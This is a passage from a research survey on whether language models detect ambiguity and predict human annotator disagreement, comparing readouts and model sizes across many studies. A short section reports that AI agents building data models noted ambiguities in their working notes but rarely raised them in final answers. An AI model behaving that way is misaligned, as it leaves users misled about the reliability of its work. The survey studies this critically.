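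The order of the labels in the prompt may also explain part of the concentration. The instructions and examples listed labels alphabetically, and 96.4% of the 8B models' predictions followed that order. When the researchers reversed the order, 71.9% followed the reversed order. A model that is going to write "anger, sadness" may therefore give anger 97% because it comes first in the list, not because sadness is doubtful. Under either explanation, first-step probabilities are a bad measure of how strongly the model supports each label.

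The researcher's choice of prompt examples also partly determines how many labels a model lists. The share of outputs with several labels roughly followed the share of prompt examples with several labels. If half the examples have two labels, a model may often list two labels without detecting any ambiguity.

### Repeated sampling repeats a forced choice

Researchers can also ask the model for a single label many times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count the answers. This works even when a company hides the token probabilities. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, Lee, An and Thorne (2023) compared readouts and took 100 samples per item to match the 100 annotators of ChaosNLI.

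Drawing that many samples takes a lot of compute, but drawing fewer can miss labels. If a model gives a label 20% of the time, ten answers will miss it 11% of the time and five answers will miss it 33% of the time. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) used five samples in one of its methods, at a temperature of 0.7. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely answer even more common. At 0.7, a model whose token probabilities are 80% and 20% gives the second answer only 12% of the time.

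Taking more samples doesn't reliably show which labels a model accepts. If the model answers immediately and the temperature is 1, each label's share of the samples approaches its token probability, and these probabilities sum to one. Each sample is also a forced choice, so a model that accepts both labels but slightly prefers neutral may answer "neutral" every time. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* reports such a collapse in Llama 3.3 70B. Repeatedly asking the model for one travel destination produced degenerate distributions at both temperatures tested, while asking for the whole distribution at once produced a much richer one.

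### Stated shares describe people better than they describe the model

The remaining readout is to ask the model to predict what share of people would give each answer, for example "neutral 55%, contradiction 45%". Ni and colleagues compared this with sampling ten answers from the model in 120 settings, which combined four model sizes from 8B to 70B, three ways of reasoning, five datasets, and prompts with and without examples. The datasets contain yes-or-no questions about hate speech, the helpfulness of chatbot replies, and positive, negative and ambiguous emotions.

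On random samples of items, stated shares had a better variance correlation than sampling in 95.0% of settings and a smaller distance from the human distribution in 92.5%. On items with strong disagreement, their distance was smaller in 98.3% of settings. At predicting the majority label, however, stated shares did better in only 28.3% of settings, and sampling was significantly better. Ni and colleagues therefore recommend stated shares for studying disagreement and base their main analysis of model size on them.

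The wording of the prompts probably explains part of this result. Ni and colleagues asked for the proportion of annotators who would say Yes when testing stated shares, but for the most likely human label when sampling. Under the sampling prompt, a model that correctly estimates that 60% of people would say Yes should answer Yes all ten times, which gives the right majority label but the wrong distribution. Asking the model to answer as one randomly chosen annotator would be a fairer test of sampling.

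Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, provide evidence that doesn't depend on that wording. They told models the exact bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from that bias. The models came much closer when they wrote a sequence of 30 flips or stated the probabilities.

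The same researchers then asked models to predict how groups of people answer survey questions. The figures below are average distances from the human distribution, measured as half the L1 distance (lower is better). Giving every option an equal share scores 0.363.

| Model | Stated shares | 30 answers in a row | Token probabilities | Token probabilities, temperature adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
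| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 0.273 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 0.296 |

With unadjusted token probabilities, all three models do worse than equal shares, and GPT-4 comes last. With stated shares, GPT-4 comes first.

However, stated shares may have little to do with the answers a model actually gives. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models to predict answers to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. On 37% of the questions, the option with the largest stated share did not have the highest token probability. The stated shares were also spread slightly too evenly. On a measure of spread, people's answers averaged 0.77, stated shares 0.83 to 0.87, and token probabilities only 0.17 to 0.51.

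A model that spreads its predictions evenly across the answers can score well by accident. When OLMo 3.1 32B wasn't told which country to imitate, the shares it stated matched Mongolia's answers second best among 66 countries and regions. Its training data contained almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolia's answers happen to be spread nearly evenly. A model that states 50% and 50% for every NLI item would also score well on ambiguous items, so tests need to include clear ones.

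Percentages written as text are also coarse. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) suggests reading the probability of each digit, since a model that writes "95" may have been close to writing "85". When the percentages don't add up to 100%, *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* rescales them. It also discards invalid answers and averages three attempts.

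Even accurate stated shares are only predictions about people, so they don't show that a model has identified either reading.

### Why the verdict on size depends on the readout

Ma and colleagues found that the larger model concentrates more on one label but tends to rank the others better. These two tendencies can push a score in opposite directions. Suppose that two models give these probabilities for John and Anna, where the label set is neutral and contradiction and the crowdworkers split five to four:

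| Model | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment | Labels above 20% | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 45% | 25% | 30% | all three | 0.60 |
| Larger | 94% | 5% | 1% | neutral | 0.79 |
| Smaller, temperature 3 | 37% | 30% | 32% | all three | 0.65 |
| Larger, temperature 3 | 63% | 24% | 14% | neutral, contradiction | 0.42 |

Without adjustment, the smaller model is closer to people's judgements and its label set has the higher F1 (0.80 against 0.67). After adjustment, the larger model is closer and its label set is exactly right. The adjustment doesn't change how either model ranks the labels, and only the larger model ranks contradiction above entailment. The larger model therefore does worse when the readout uses raw probabilities, mostly because its probabilities are more concentrated, and better when the readout uses the ranking.

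Real comparisons also depend on the readout. Ma and colleagues compared several readouts with the shares of annotators who had chosen each label. One of them asks a separate question about each label, namely whether it is "reasonable", so the probabilities for different labels need not sum to one. Another takes the highest probability that a label reaches at any step while the model writes its list. In the example with anger and disgust, both labels would then get more than 90%. The L1 distances, added up over all the labels, were:

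| Readout | Emotions in comments, 8B | Emotions in comments, 70B | Moral concerns, 8B | Moral concerns, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step, each label compared with "none" | 5.42 | 4.71 | 4.82 | 1.85 |
| Written list | 1.49 | 1.31 | 2.21 | 1.07 |
| Separate question for each label | 3.21 | 1.32 | 3.03 | 1.27 |
| Highest probability at any step | 1.44 | 1.27 | 1.58 | 0.92 |

The 70B model is closer to people than the 8B model in every row, but by very different amounts. On the emotion data, its distance is 12% smaller with written lists and 59% smaller with separate questions. For the last readout on the emotion data, however, the 8B model has the better negative log-likelihood, a score that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily (3.00 against 4.04 for the 70B model; lower is better). These tests used only 200 items per dataset. BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained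 on the annotators' labels, had lower L1 distances than either Llama model.

The form of the answer can reverse a comparison between model sizes. Lee and colleagues tested Google's Flan-T5 models with 3 and 11 billion parameters on 300 ChaosNLI items. The 11B model was further from the human distribution than the 3B model when they used token probabilities (0.258 against 0.253, on a square-root version of JSD) or sampled the number of an option (0.263 against 0.236). It was closer when they sampled the label's name (0.232 against 0.238). The first and third of these differences are tiny.

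The best readout for a model can depend as much on its training as on its size. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), which compares models with people on behavioural tasks, most general-purpose models were more accurate with stated shares than with sampled answers. Centaur-70B, one of the models specialised in human behaviour, ranked second with sampled answers and last with stated shares.

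## Whether larger models recognise more readings

A model can output the right label set, or predict how people's answers will split, without identifying any reading. Stricter tests require the model to write out the readings, accept them when someone else proposes them, or act differently because of them. Larger models do better on some of these tests, but few comparisons isolate size, and the results depend heavily on how researchers ask.

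### AmbiEnt's tests from 2023

In one of the best-known early tests on the ambiguous items in AmbiEnt, Liu and colleagues asked models to rewrite each sentence once for each reading and label each rewrite. The prompt stated that there was an ambiguity and included four solved examples. For 50 items, three crowdworkers judged the rewrites without knowing that a model had written them. An answer counted as correct only if most of them accepted every rewrite as a possible interpretation and chose the same labels as the model. GPT-4 succeeded on 32% of the items, while crowdworkers confirmed the linguists' readings and labels on 89.7%.

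With 50 items, the margin of error on GPT-4's score is about 13 percentage points. The score may also overstate GPT-4's ability, because models sometimes used a shortcut. One premise was "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", and the hypothesis was that he follows his dreams. ChatGPT repeated the premise and added "and therefore does follow his dreams" for one reading and "does not" for the other. These additions happen to force different readings, but they don't show that the model can identify the ambiguous words.

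Another test gave models a possible interpretation and four statements about it, each to be marked true or false:

| Statement about the ambiguous sentence | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| This may mean: [interpretation] | true |
| This does not necessarily mean: [interpretation] | true |
| This cannot mean: [interpretation] | false |
| This can only mean: [interpretation] | false |

GPT-4 was right 63.0% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It got all four statements right for only 2.5% of the interpretations, below the 6.25% expected from guessing. For 76% of pairs of interpretations of the same sentence, it also contradicted itself by agreeing that the sentence may mean either one, that it can only mean the first, and that it can only mean the second. One explanation is that GPT-4 judged whether each interpretation was a fair paraphrase and paid little attention to the word "only".

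A third test examined what models expect to come next. If a model treats a sentence as having two readings, text that would naturally follow either one should not surprise it much. Let *a* be the ambiguous sentence and *d* a rewrite with only one reading. The researchers let the model write 100 continuations, *c*, of *d*, and averaged

log P(c | d) − log P(c | a).

This average estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse the model predicts the continuations after *a* than after *d*. Suppose a model gives a reading the weight *w*, so that P(c | a) is *w* × P(c | d) plus a contribution from the other readings. P(c | a) is then at least *w* × P(c | d), so the divergence is at most log(1/*w*). This upper bound is 0.69 if two readings have equal weight, and 3.0 for a reading with a weight of 5%.

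Liu and colleagues compared the true readings with a distractor instead of applying a limit of this kind. They made the distractor by replacing a noun in the ambiguous sentence, such as "school" with "library". A model passed if the divergence was larger for the distractor than for every true reading, which happens 32.8% of the time by chance. FLAN-T5 did best, at 81.0%. However, a model could pass without recognising two readings just by keeping to the topic, because continuations about libraries are off topic after a sentence about schools.

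| Model | Written readings correct | True-or-false accuracy | Continuation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 0% | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| LLaMA 65B | 10% | 55.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2% | 57.8% | 75.7% |
| InstructGPT | 4% | 49.6% | 71.4% |
| ChatGPT | 18% | 57.7% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 63.0% | not tested |

This table doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the six models also differ in their training text, design and post-training. OpenAI has also not published the size of GPT-4. The known sizes don't predict the results. FLAN-T5, the smallest model, came last at writing readings and first on continuations. LLaMA, with 65 billion parameters, got five of the 50 written answers right, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, got one.

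Exact match can vary widely between models of the same size. The six fine-tuned classifiers, which predict label sets without stating any readings, all started from the same language model, but their exact match ranged from 15.8% to 43.6%. One of them also proved useful for checking political claims. It flagged 88.8% of the claims whose published fact-checks mentioned an ambiguity. About seven in eight of the claims it flagged had fact-checks that mentioned none, but the researchers found that many of these claims were ambiguous too.

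### Size and human feedback together

A proper test of size compares models trained by the same method but with different numbers of parameters. Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) came close to this in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*. They used OpenAI's GPT-3 series, which from smallest to largest consists of ada, babbage, curie and davinci, and tested both base models and versions OpenAI had trained further on human feedback.

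In the AmbiBench benchmark, the sentences are clear but the task is ambiguous. A model is given "The duck is in the canyon" labelled X, and must infer whether X stands for animals or for outdoor places. Either an instruction or further examples can settle this. AmbiBench has six such tasks, in three pairs.

With a clear instruction and two examples, only the largest models trained with human feedback came close to people's near-perfect accuracy. The base version of davinci did poorly, and so did the smaller models trained with feedback. The researchers also gave models up to 20 examples, one after another, to see how quickly they worked out the task. In this test, the base version of curie reliably beat the larger davinci. Training with human feedback lowered accuracy for curie-sized models but greatly raised it for davinci-sized ones. The feedback-trained text-davinci-002 outperformed the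 human participants, who may have been tired or distracted by the end.

Tamkin and colleagues conclude that size and human feedback help in combination but that neither is enough alone. A further experiment suggests that practice with ambiguous tasks did as much for davinci as OpenAI's feedback training. They fine-tuned the base version of davinci on 272 examples from four of the tasks, and it matched the feedback-trained text-davinci-002 on the other two. Fine-tuning on similar examples without the ambiguity brought no improvement.

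AmbiBench tests whether a model can use evidence to choose between two interpretations, not whether it can report that there are two. The ideal learner in the study guesses until the examples rule out one interpretation, then always answers correctly. It gets no credit for pointing out the ambiguity before that.

### Writing both meanings as logical formulas

*Zero and Few-Shot Semantic Parsing with Ambiguous Inputs* (Stengel-Eskin, Rawlins and Van Durme, 2023) tested whether models produce both readings of an ambiguous sentence. The models translated sentences into logical formulas, with a different formula for each reading. For "The boy saw the man with the telescope", in one formula the boy uses the telescope to see the man, and in the other the man has it. The dataset covers this and four other types of ambiguity, including pronouns ("Mary saw the woman and she smiled") and conjunctions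 ("the man drank and ate or swam"). The study varied model size within one family, CodeGen, from 350 million to 16 billion parameters.

In one experiment, the prompt contained the parts needed for both formulas but no example of the ambiguity. For the telescope sentence, it showed how to translate "the boy saw the man", "the boy saw with the telescope" and "the boy with the telescope". The researchers checked whether both correct formulas were among the model's five most probable outputs. For three of the five types of ambiguity, this never happened with a model of any size.

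In another experiment, the prompt did contain ambiguous sentences, ten of them, and a share *r* of these had one type of formula while the rest had the other. The researchers varied *r* from 0 to 100%. A model that learns from the prompt should produce each type of formula about as often as the prompt does. They measured the error in two ways:

- output error = |share of outputs with the first formula − r| + |share with the second − (1 − r)|
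- probability error = (P − r)², where P is the probability of the first formula when the model can choose only between the two correct ones

Averaged over the five types of ambiguity, the CodeGen results are:

| CodeGen size | Both formulas in top five, pronouns | Both formulas in top five, conjunctions | Output error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 0% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.08 |
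| 2 billion | 0.5% | 0% | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 6 billion | 0% | 3.5% | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 16 billion | 3.5% | 15% | 0.28 | 0.06 |

The output error falls steadily with model size, while the probability error hardly changes beyond 2 billion parameters. The output error also counts malformed or wrong formulas, so a model that never writes either formula correctly has an output error of 1. Llama 13B had this score on every type of ambiguity, although its probability error was as low as the other models'. Much of the gain from size therefore seems to come from writing formulas better rather than from a better grasp of the two readings.

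The probability errors are also less impressive than they look, because a model that ignored the prompt and always gave each formula 50% would have an error of only 0.10. The three larger CodeGen models also had an error of 0.10 on pronouns. They did clearly better, mostly at 0.03 to 0.06, on sentences such as "every cow saw a dog", where there may be one dog or several.

In the experiment without ambiguous examples, size had a real but small effect, limited to two types of ambiguity. Instruction tuning made a similar difference without a change in size. Llama 13B never had both formulas in its top five, but Vicuna 13B, which is Llama 13B after instruction tuning, had both for 4% of the pronoun sentences and 9.5% of the conjunctions. GPT-3.5 never had both, although it wrote one of the two formulas almost perfectly for some types.

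### Preferred readings of "every" and "a"

Sentences with two words like "every" and "a" have a scope ambiguity. In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models*, Kamath, Schuster and colleagues (2024) tested versions of GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on almost 1,000 such sentences. Several models were sensitive to the ambiguity in much the same way as people, and some identified the reading that people prefer with over 90% accuracy. These results are more encouraging than those from AmbiEnt, but picking the preferred reading is easier than finding both. The study mainly compares models from several families with people, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

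Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, extended this work to Chinese. They put sentences such as "Every child climbed a tree" after a story that fits one reading (a different tree for each child) or the other (the same tree for all), and measured how unlikely the sentence was under each model. Only two of their seven models, BERT-base and BERT-large, allow a clean comparison of size. Both preferred the different-trees reading in English, as people do. In Chinese, where people prefer that reading even more strongly, BERT-base had no preference and BERT-large preferred the same-tree reading, so the larger model was less like people. But BERT-large has only 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so this result is weak evidence about today's models.

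### Twelve models on Chinese sentences

A more recent study varied size within three families. Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, created a dataset of 5,712 Chinese sentences and phrases, CHA-Gen, 42% of them ambiguous. In one example, the same words can mean "protect the owner's cat" or "the cat that protects its owner". They asked post-trained models whether each item was ambiguous, with only yes or no as possible answers, and repeated the test on an older dataset, CHAmbi. The table shows macro F1, here the average of the F1 for yes and the F1 for no:

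| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | CHA-Gen | CHAmbi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 0.53, 0.30, 0.37, 0.46 | 0.30, 0.32, 0.32, 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.39, 0.51, 0.59, 0.45 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.48, 0.45 |
| Qwen3 | 4, 8, 14, 32 | 0.30, 0.43, 0.41, 0.48 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.42, 0.47 |

The Qwen3 scores on CHA-Gen rise from 0.30 to 0.48 with model size, but the largest model was less biased than the smallest without being noticeably better at telling the two kinds of sentence apart. The smallest answered yes to nearly everything, while the largest gave more balanced answers that were right only 52% of the time. A model that always answers yes would score 0.30 on this dataset, and one that guesses at random would score 0.50. The Gemma 3 family did best on CHA-Gen at its smallest size, and Qwen2.5 did best at 14 billion parameters.

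Mo and colleagues also showed models an ambiguous and an unambiguous sentence together and asked which was more likely to cause ambiguity. On CHA-Gen, all twelve models scored between 51% and 56%, where chance is 50%. Letting models reason step by step gave more balanced answers and better macro F1 scores in most cases, but the task remained hard. The researchers warn that one-word answers can underestimate what a model can do.

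### Newer models list more of the answers they know

The most favourable evidence that larger models recognise more readings comes from a study of newer models. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) point out that a question can have more valid answers than a model knows. A model asked who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* can see that there are two answers only if it knows both the 1967 film (Sterling Holloway) and the 2016 film (Scarlett Johansson).

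The researchers gave each model fully specified versions of ambiguous questions from AmbigQA and recorded which answers it reliably got right. The larger and more capable models reliably got more answers right, but even the strongest got far fewer than the dataset lists. This part measures knowledge rather than recognition of different readings, because each question already specifies one reading.

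They also asked each model to list all plausible answers to the original question, and compared the list with the answers the model had shown it knew. The results on 100 carefully checked questions were:

| Model | F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.23 | 15% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 0.41 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.59 | 28% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.68 | 35% |

These differences are large, and the comparison mostly avoids penalising models for missing knowledge. Missing knowledge still lowers the scores of small models, because a model that can't produce any of the accepted answers gets an F1 of zero whatever it lists. Only the two Qwen3 models are from the same family, and they differ in design as well as size. The larger one uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Its F1 is much higher than the smaller model's, but its exact match is slightly lower.

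The stronger model's advantage also disappeared on a different task, 96 ambiguous requests to search a database. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 had almost the same F1 (0.53 and 0.52), and GPT-5.4-mini listed the exact set more often (28% against 11%). GPT-5.5 may have had longer lists to complete, since it probably recognised more of the valid searches. The study is good evidence that stronger models name more alternatives when prompted for them, at least for factual questions, but weaker evidence that parameter count alone is the reason.

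### Models can register an ambiguity without reporting it

*Trick or Neat* (Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts with probes as ways to find out whether a model has detected ambiguity. Probes are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states. If a probe can predict from those states whether a sentence is ambiguous, the states must contain that information in some form.

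One study tested four post-trained models, all of about 7 billion parameters, so its results can't show whether larger models recognise more readings. Changing single words in 40 ambiguous sentences produced 1,529 variants. For example, "The man saw the woman with the telescope" stays ambiguous if "telescope" becomes "binoculars", but not if it becomes "book", because people don't use books to see things. Averaged over eight prompts, the models' accuracy on such sentences was 36% to 53%. On AmbiEnt, three of the models scored 64% to 70% and Gemma scored 30%. About 65% of AmbiEnt items are unambiguous, so calling every item unambiguous would score about as well as the best model.

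Probes did far better. On 142 variants of the telescope sentence, they were at least 90% accurate when they used the model's state at the last noun or the final punctuation mark, and 85% to 90% accurate when they used its state at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers.

Despite this striking gap, the probes may not have detected ambiguity itself. All 142 sentences are versions of one sentence, and their labels depend largely on whether the last noun is something people see with. A probe could succeed by separating telescopes and cameras from books and dresses, a distinction that any competent language model represents. These models process text from left to right, so their state at the first noun can't reflect a later one. Probes still reached 60% to 70% there, presumably because of the proportions of the two labels or other differences in wording, which is further reason for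 caution. A convincing test would train the probe on some types of ambiguity and test it on others.

Translation gives evidence without a probe. Mo and colleagues had models translate each Chinese sentence into English 50 times, grouped the translations by meaning, and calculated the entropy, −Σ p log p, where *p* is the share of translations in each group. The entropy is zero if all the translations mean the same, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings. For all 11 models and both datasets, the average entropy was higher for ambiguous sentences than for similar unambiguous ones. Some of these models are from the same families as models that could barely beat chance with yes-or-no answers.

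Here, model size had no consistent effect on the gap in entropy between ambiguous and unambiguous sentences. For the Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the gap was 0.30, 0.25 and 0.24 on CHA-Gen, and 0.08, 0.05 and 0.10 on CHAmbi. Post-training had a larger effect, making translations vary much less overall. The base version of Qwen2.5 7B translated the phrase about the cat one way 40% of the time and the other way 42%, while the post-trained version gave the same reading every time. The post-trained models also had much smaller entropy gaps, but in relative terms they were about as sensitive to ambiguity as the base models. For Qwen2.5 32B on CHA-Gen, entropy was 24% higher for ambiguous sentences before post-training and 26% higher after it.

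The same pattern appears in ordinary question answering. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Alibaba on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions instead, even the models that sought clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The models asked for clarification even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

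The first half of this comparison overstates the models' ability, because many of them also called clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4 had the opposite bias. It was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but recognised only 15% to 27% of the ambiguous ones, so a strong general model can be among the worst at this task. The second half may understate the models' ability, because the instructions asked for a direct answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap for problems that have no solution. The internal states of reasoning models reflect whether a problem can be solved, but their answers often don't indicate when it can't.

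People don't always ask for clarification either. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person tells another how to build something. Expressions such as "the same thing" were sometimes ambiguous, but the researchers found only one case where a person asked a clarifying question near such an ambiguity. People usually guessed and carried on, even when a wrong guess meant redoing work. Failing to ask is therefore weak evidence that a model, or a person, has noticed only one reading.

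### Agents that choose silently

A wrong guess does more harm when a model works alone for hours. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026), in *Ambig-DS*, tested this with AI agents that build statistical models from data. In 51 tasks, they obscured what the agent should predict. One original task was to predict the number of bicycles rented, recorded in a column called "count". In the ambiguous version, that column has a meaningless name, a second column looks equally plausible, and the instruction is only to predict "value". In another 61 tasks, they hid how the work would be scored.

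None of the five agents reliably pointed out the problem. They predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of the runs, but these percentages don't measure how well an agent recognises ambiguity, because nothing in the task reveals the intended column and a guess will be wrong about half the time. The final answers are more telling, since the agents raised the problem there in at most 4% of runs, even when they had acknowledged it in their working notes.

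Google and OpenAI each had a lighter and a stronger model in the study, which allows a rough comparison by size. The companies have not published the sizes, and the two Google models are from slightly different versions. When the scoring rule was missing, agents failed silently either by optimising for the wrong rule or by submitting something trivial, such as the same prediction for every case:

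| Agent | Wrong column | Silent failure, scoring rule hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (lighter) | 43% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (stronger) | 39% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano (lighter) | 47% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 (stronger) | 63% | 19% |

Google's stronger model failed silently more often than its lighter one, but OpenAI's stronger model did so much less often than its lighter one, so there is no sign of a general benefit from scale.

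The agents did much better when they could ask one question of a helper that knew the answer. Both Gemini models then predicted the intended column in 96% of runs. But whether agents asked depended on the instructions. Agents encouraged to ask questions also asked about fully specified tasks, often about matters of style. When the instructions discouraged questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro still asked about 94% of the tasks with an unclear column and none of the clear ones. Under the same instructions, GPT-5.4 never asked about a missing scoring rule.

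An earlier paper, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), tested 20 models on a broader set of questions, drawn from 20 datasets, that a careful assistant should decline to answer definitively. It also found that scaling was "of little use", and that training models to reason made them abstain 24% less on average. Only some of the benchmark's questions are underspecified; others have false premises or unknown answers. A model can also handle an underspecified question well without abstaining, by answering each reading.

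### Does a failed prompt show a lack of ability?

A prompt about ambiguity tests whether a model can identify the readings, apply the researcher's standard for what counts as ambiguous, and give its answer in the required form. A failure at any of these steps produces the same wrong answer.

Mo and colleagues read the reasoning of Qwen3 32B and found clear cases of failure after the first step. One Chinese phrase can mean "all the damaged machinery" or "the completely damaged machinery". The model wrote out both meanings, rated the first as more natural, and answered that the phrase was not ambiguous. It had recognised both readings but applied a stricter standard than the researchers. In other cases it failed at the first step, for example by stating that a phrase about a gardener who tends a garden had no other interpretation, when the phrase can also mean "take care of the garden's gardener".

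The standard for ambiguity is open to dispute. Karamolegkou and colleagues mark "The man saw the woman with the book" as unambiguous because one of its two grammatical structures makes no sense. Their standard therefore counts "ambiguous" as a wrong answer, even though the grammar allows two structures. Defining "ambiguous" in the prompt would remove this source of error, and asking for the readings themselves would avoid the term.

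The AmbiBench result is the best reason not to assume that a model is unable to recognise ambiguity just because it fails to do so. The base version of davinci seemed incapable when it was only prompted, but it improved after training on 272 examples, even on features that weren't in the training data. That is probably too few examples to teach the skill from scratch. Gemini 3.1 Pro likewise didn't mention that tasks were ambiguous until it had a way to ask about them.

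However, information that a model never uses does little to help the person relying on it. A probe needs labelled examples to find the signal, and a user has none. Someone who asks an agent to predict "value" gets the wrong column whether or not the agent's internal state, or even its notes, showed that the request was ambiguous. What a model reports under ordinary instructions is therefore the right measure for deciding whether to trust it, although it is a poor measure of what the model can do.

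Comparisons of model size can easily confuse noticing several readings with reporting them. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, so they may score higher on a test that asks about ambiguity without noticing more readings than smaller models do. They may also notice more readings but not mention them. To separate these possibilities, a study would need to compare models of several sizes from one family, testing each with a clear definition of ambiguity, a request to list the readings, and an ordinary task in which it can ask for clarification.

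## Whether larger models reproduce human disagreement

Predicting how people's answers will split is a different ability from finding the possible readings of a text. A 2020 study found that larger models were not reliably better at this prediction, a 2024 study found that they were, and two 2025 studies found that the effect of size depended on how much people disagreed. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested differently trained models on different kinds of items, and some claimed more than their results supported.

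### The 2020 result concerns small classifiers

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, compared the base and large versions of the language models BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. The base versions have a little over 100 million parameters and the large ones about 350 million. The researchers trained each model as a classifier on NLI items with one label each, then compared its probabilities with the 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI. To see how close a good prediction could get, they also collected 100 votes from a new group of people for 200 items in each part of the dataset.

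The table gives the average distance from the original votes, with the base version first and the large version second. These figures are square roots of the JSD, so they look larger than the plain JSD values in earlier tables.

| Model | MNLI items | SNLI items | Choosing an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.306, 0.315 | 0.235, 0.230 | 0.321, 0.306 |
| XLNet | 0.307, 0.312 | 0.233, 0.226 | 0.268, 0.228 |
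| RoBERTa | 0.307, 0.311 | 0.229, 0.221 | 0.239, 0.213 |
| Equal probabilities | 0.302 | 0.383 | 0.321 |
| New group of people | 0.070 | 0.061 | 0.042 |

In Nie and colleagues' study, the large version of a model was closer to people's distribution of answers than the smaller version in six of the nine comparisons. It was further away only on the MNLI items, by less than 0.01 each time, and on those items no model of either size did better than assigning equal probability to every label. The study's conclusion that large models are "not always better" is accurate, but later papers have overstated it. Madaan and colleagues, for example, cite the study as finding that better or larger models do not have distributions more similar to people's.

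Whether larger models come closer to human disagreement also depends on the measure. Nie and colleagues also reported the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which rises sharply when a model gives almost no probability to a label that some people chose. On the explanation task, the larger XLNet had a lower JSD-based distance than the smaller one (0.228 versus 0.268) but a higher Kullback–Leibler divergence (1.82 versus 1.02). It was closer to people on most of the distribution but made worse errors on the rarer answers.

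All the large versions predicted the majority label better, but more accurate models were not reliably closer to the votes. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, had the lowest accuracy on the MNLI items but the best Kullback–Leibler divergence, probably because it spread its probability widely across the labels.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. The models it compares differ in size by a factor of about three, and all are far smaller than current ones. The classifiers were also trained on single labels, which did little to teach them to reproduce a split vote.

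### Base models move closer to people as they grow

Madaan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the six base models whose accuracy under relabelling was described in an earlier section. They presented each ChaosNLI item as a multiple-choice question and converted the probabilities of the answer letters into a label distribution. The three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, were trained on the same amount of text, so size is the main difference between them.

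In all three parts of ChaosNLI, the larger models had a lower JSD from the human votes. Madaan and colleagues also trained an 8B and a 70B model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens, and the JSD fell steadily during training. Every fully trained model was closer to the human votes than a baseline that gives each label equal probability, but much further from them than a second group of people was.

This is good evidence that size helps base models on average. The comparison with the older classifiers is less reliable, because Madaan and colleagues describe their measure as a divergence, while the 2020 figures are square roots of divergences. The trend within the Llama family doesn't depend on that comparison.

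The fall in JSD doesn't make clear what the larger models have become better at. A model must be able to do NLI to predict the votes, and the 8B model's top answer matched the majority of the 100 annotators on only about half of the MNLI items. Some of the fall must therefore come from getting more majority labels right, which a model can do without predicting any disagreement.

Madaan and colleagues also sorted the items by the entropy of the human votes. The 405B model was often almost perfect where people agreed, but its accuracy fell much more than the 8B model's as disagreement increased. Its accuracy started much higher, so the steeper fall doesn't mean it was worse on disputed items. A small model makes many mistakes even on clear items, while most of a large model's remaining mistakes are on items that divide people. Human disagreement therefore predicts where the large model will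 miss the majority label, but this isn't evidence that the model can predict the disagreement. Breaking down the JSD by level of disagreement would test that ability more directly.

### Post-trained models gain less on disputed items

Ni and colleagues made that distinction with post-trained models from 8 to 671 billion parameters. They used the same questions as in their comparison of readouts, about hate speech, chatbot replies and three kinds of emotion, and asked each model what share of annotators would answer Yes. From each of the five datasets, they drew a random sample of 1,000 items and a separate set of 200 disputed items, where at least two annotators and at least a third of the total had chosen the minority answer.

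The researchers tested the models in 30 settings, which combined five datasets, prompts with and without worked examples, and three ways of answering. In the first two ways, an ordinary post-trained model either answered at once or reasoned step by step first. The third used a reasoning model, trained either with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, or to imitate a model trained that way. For each setting, the researchers correlated performance with the logarithm of the number of parameters.

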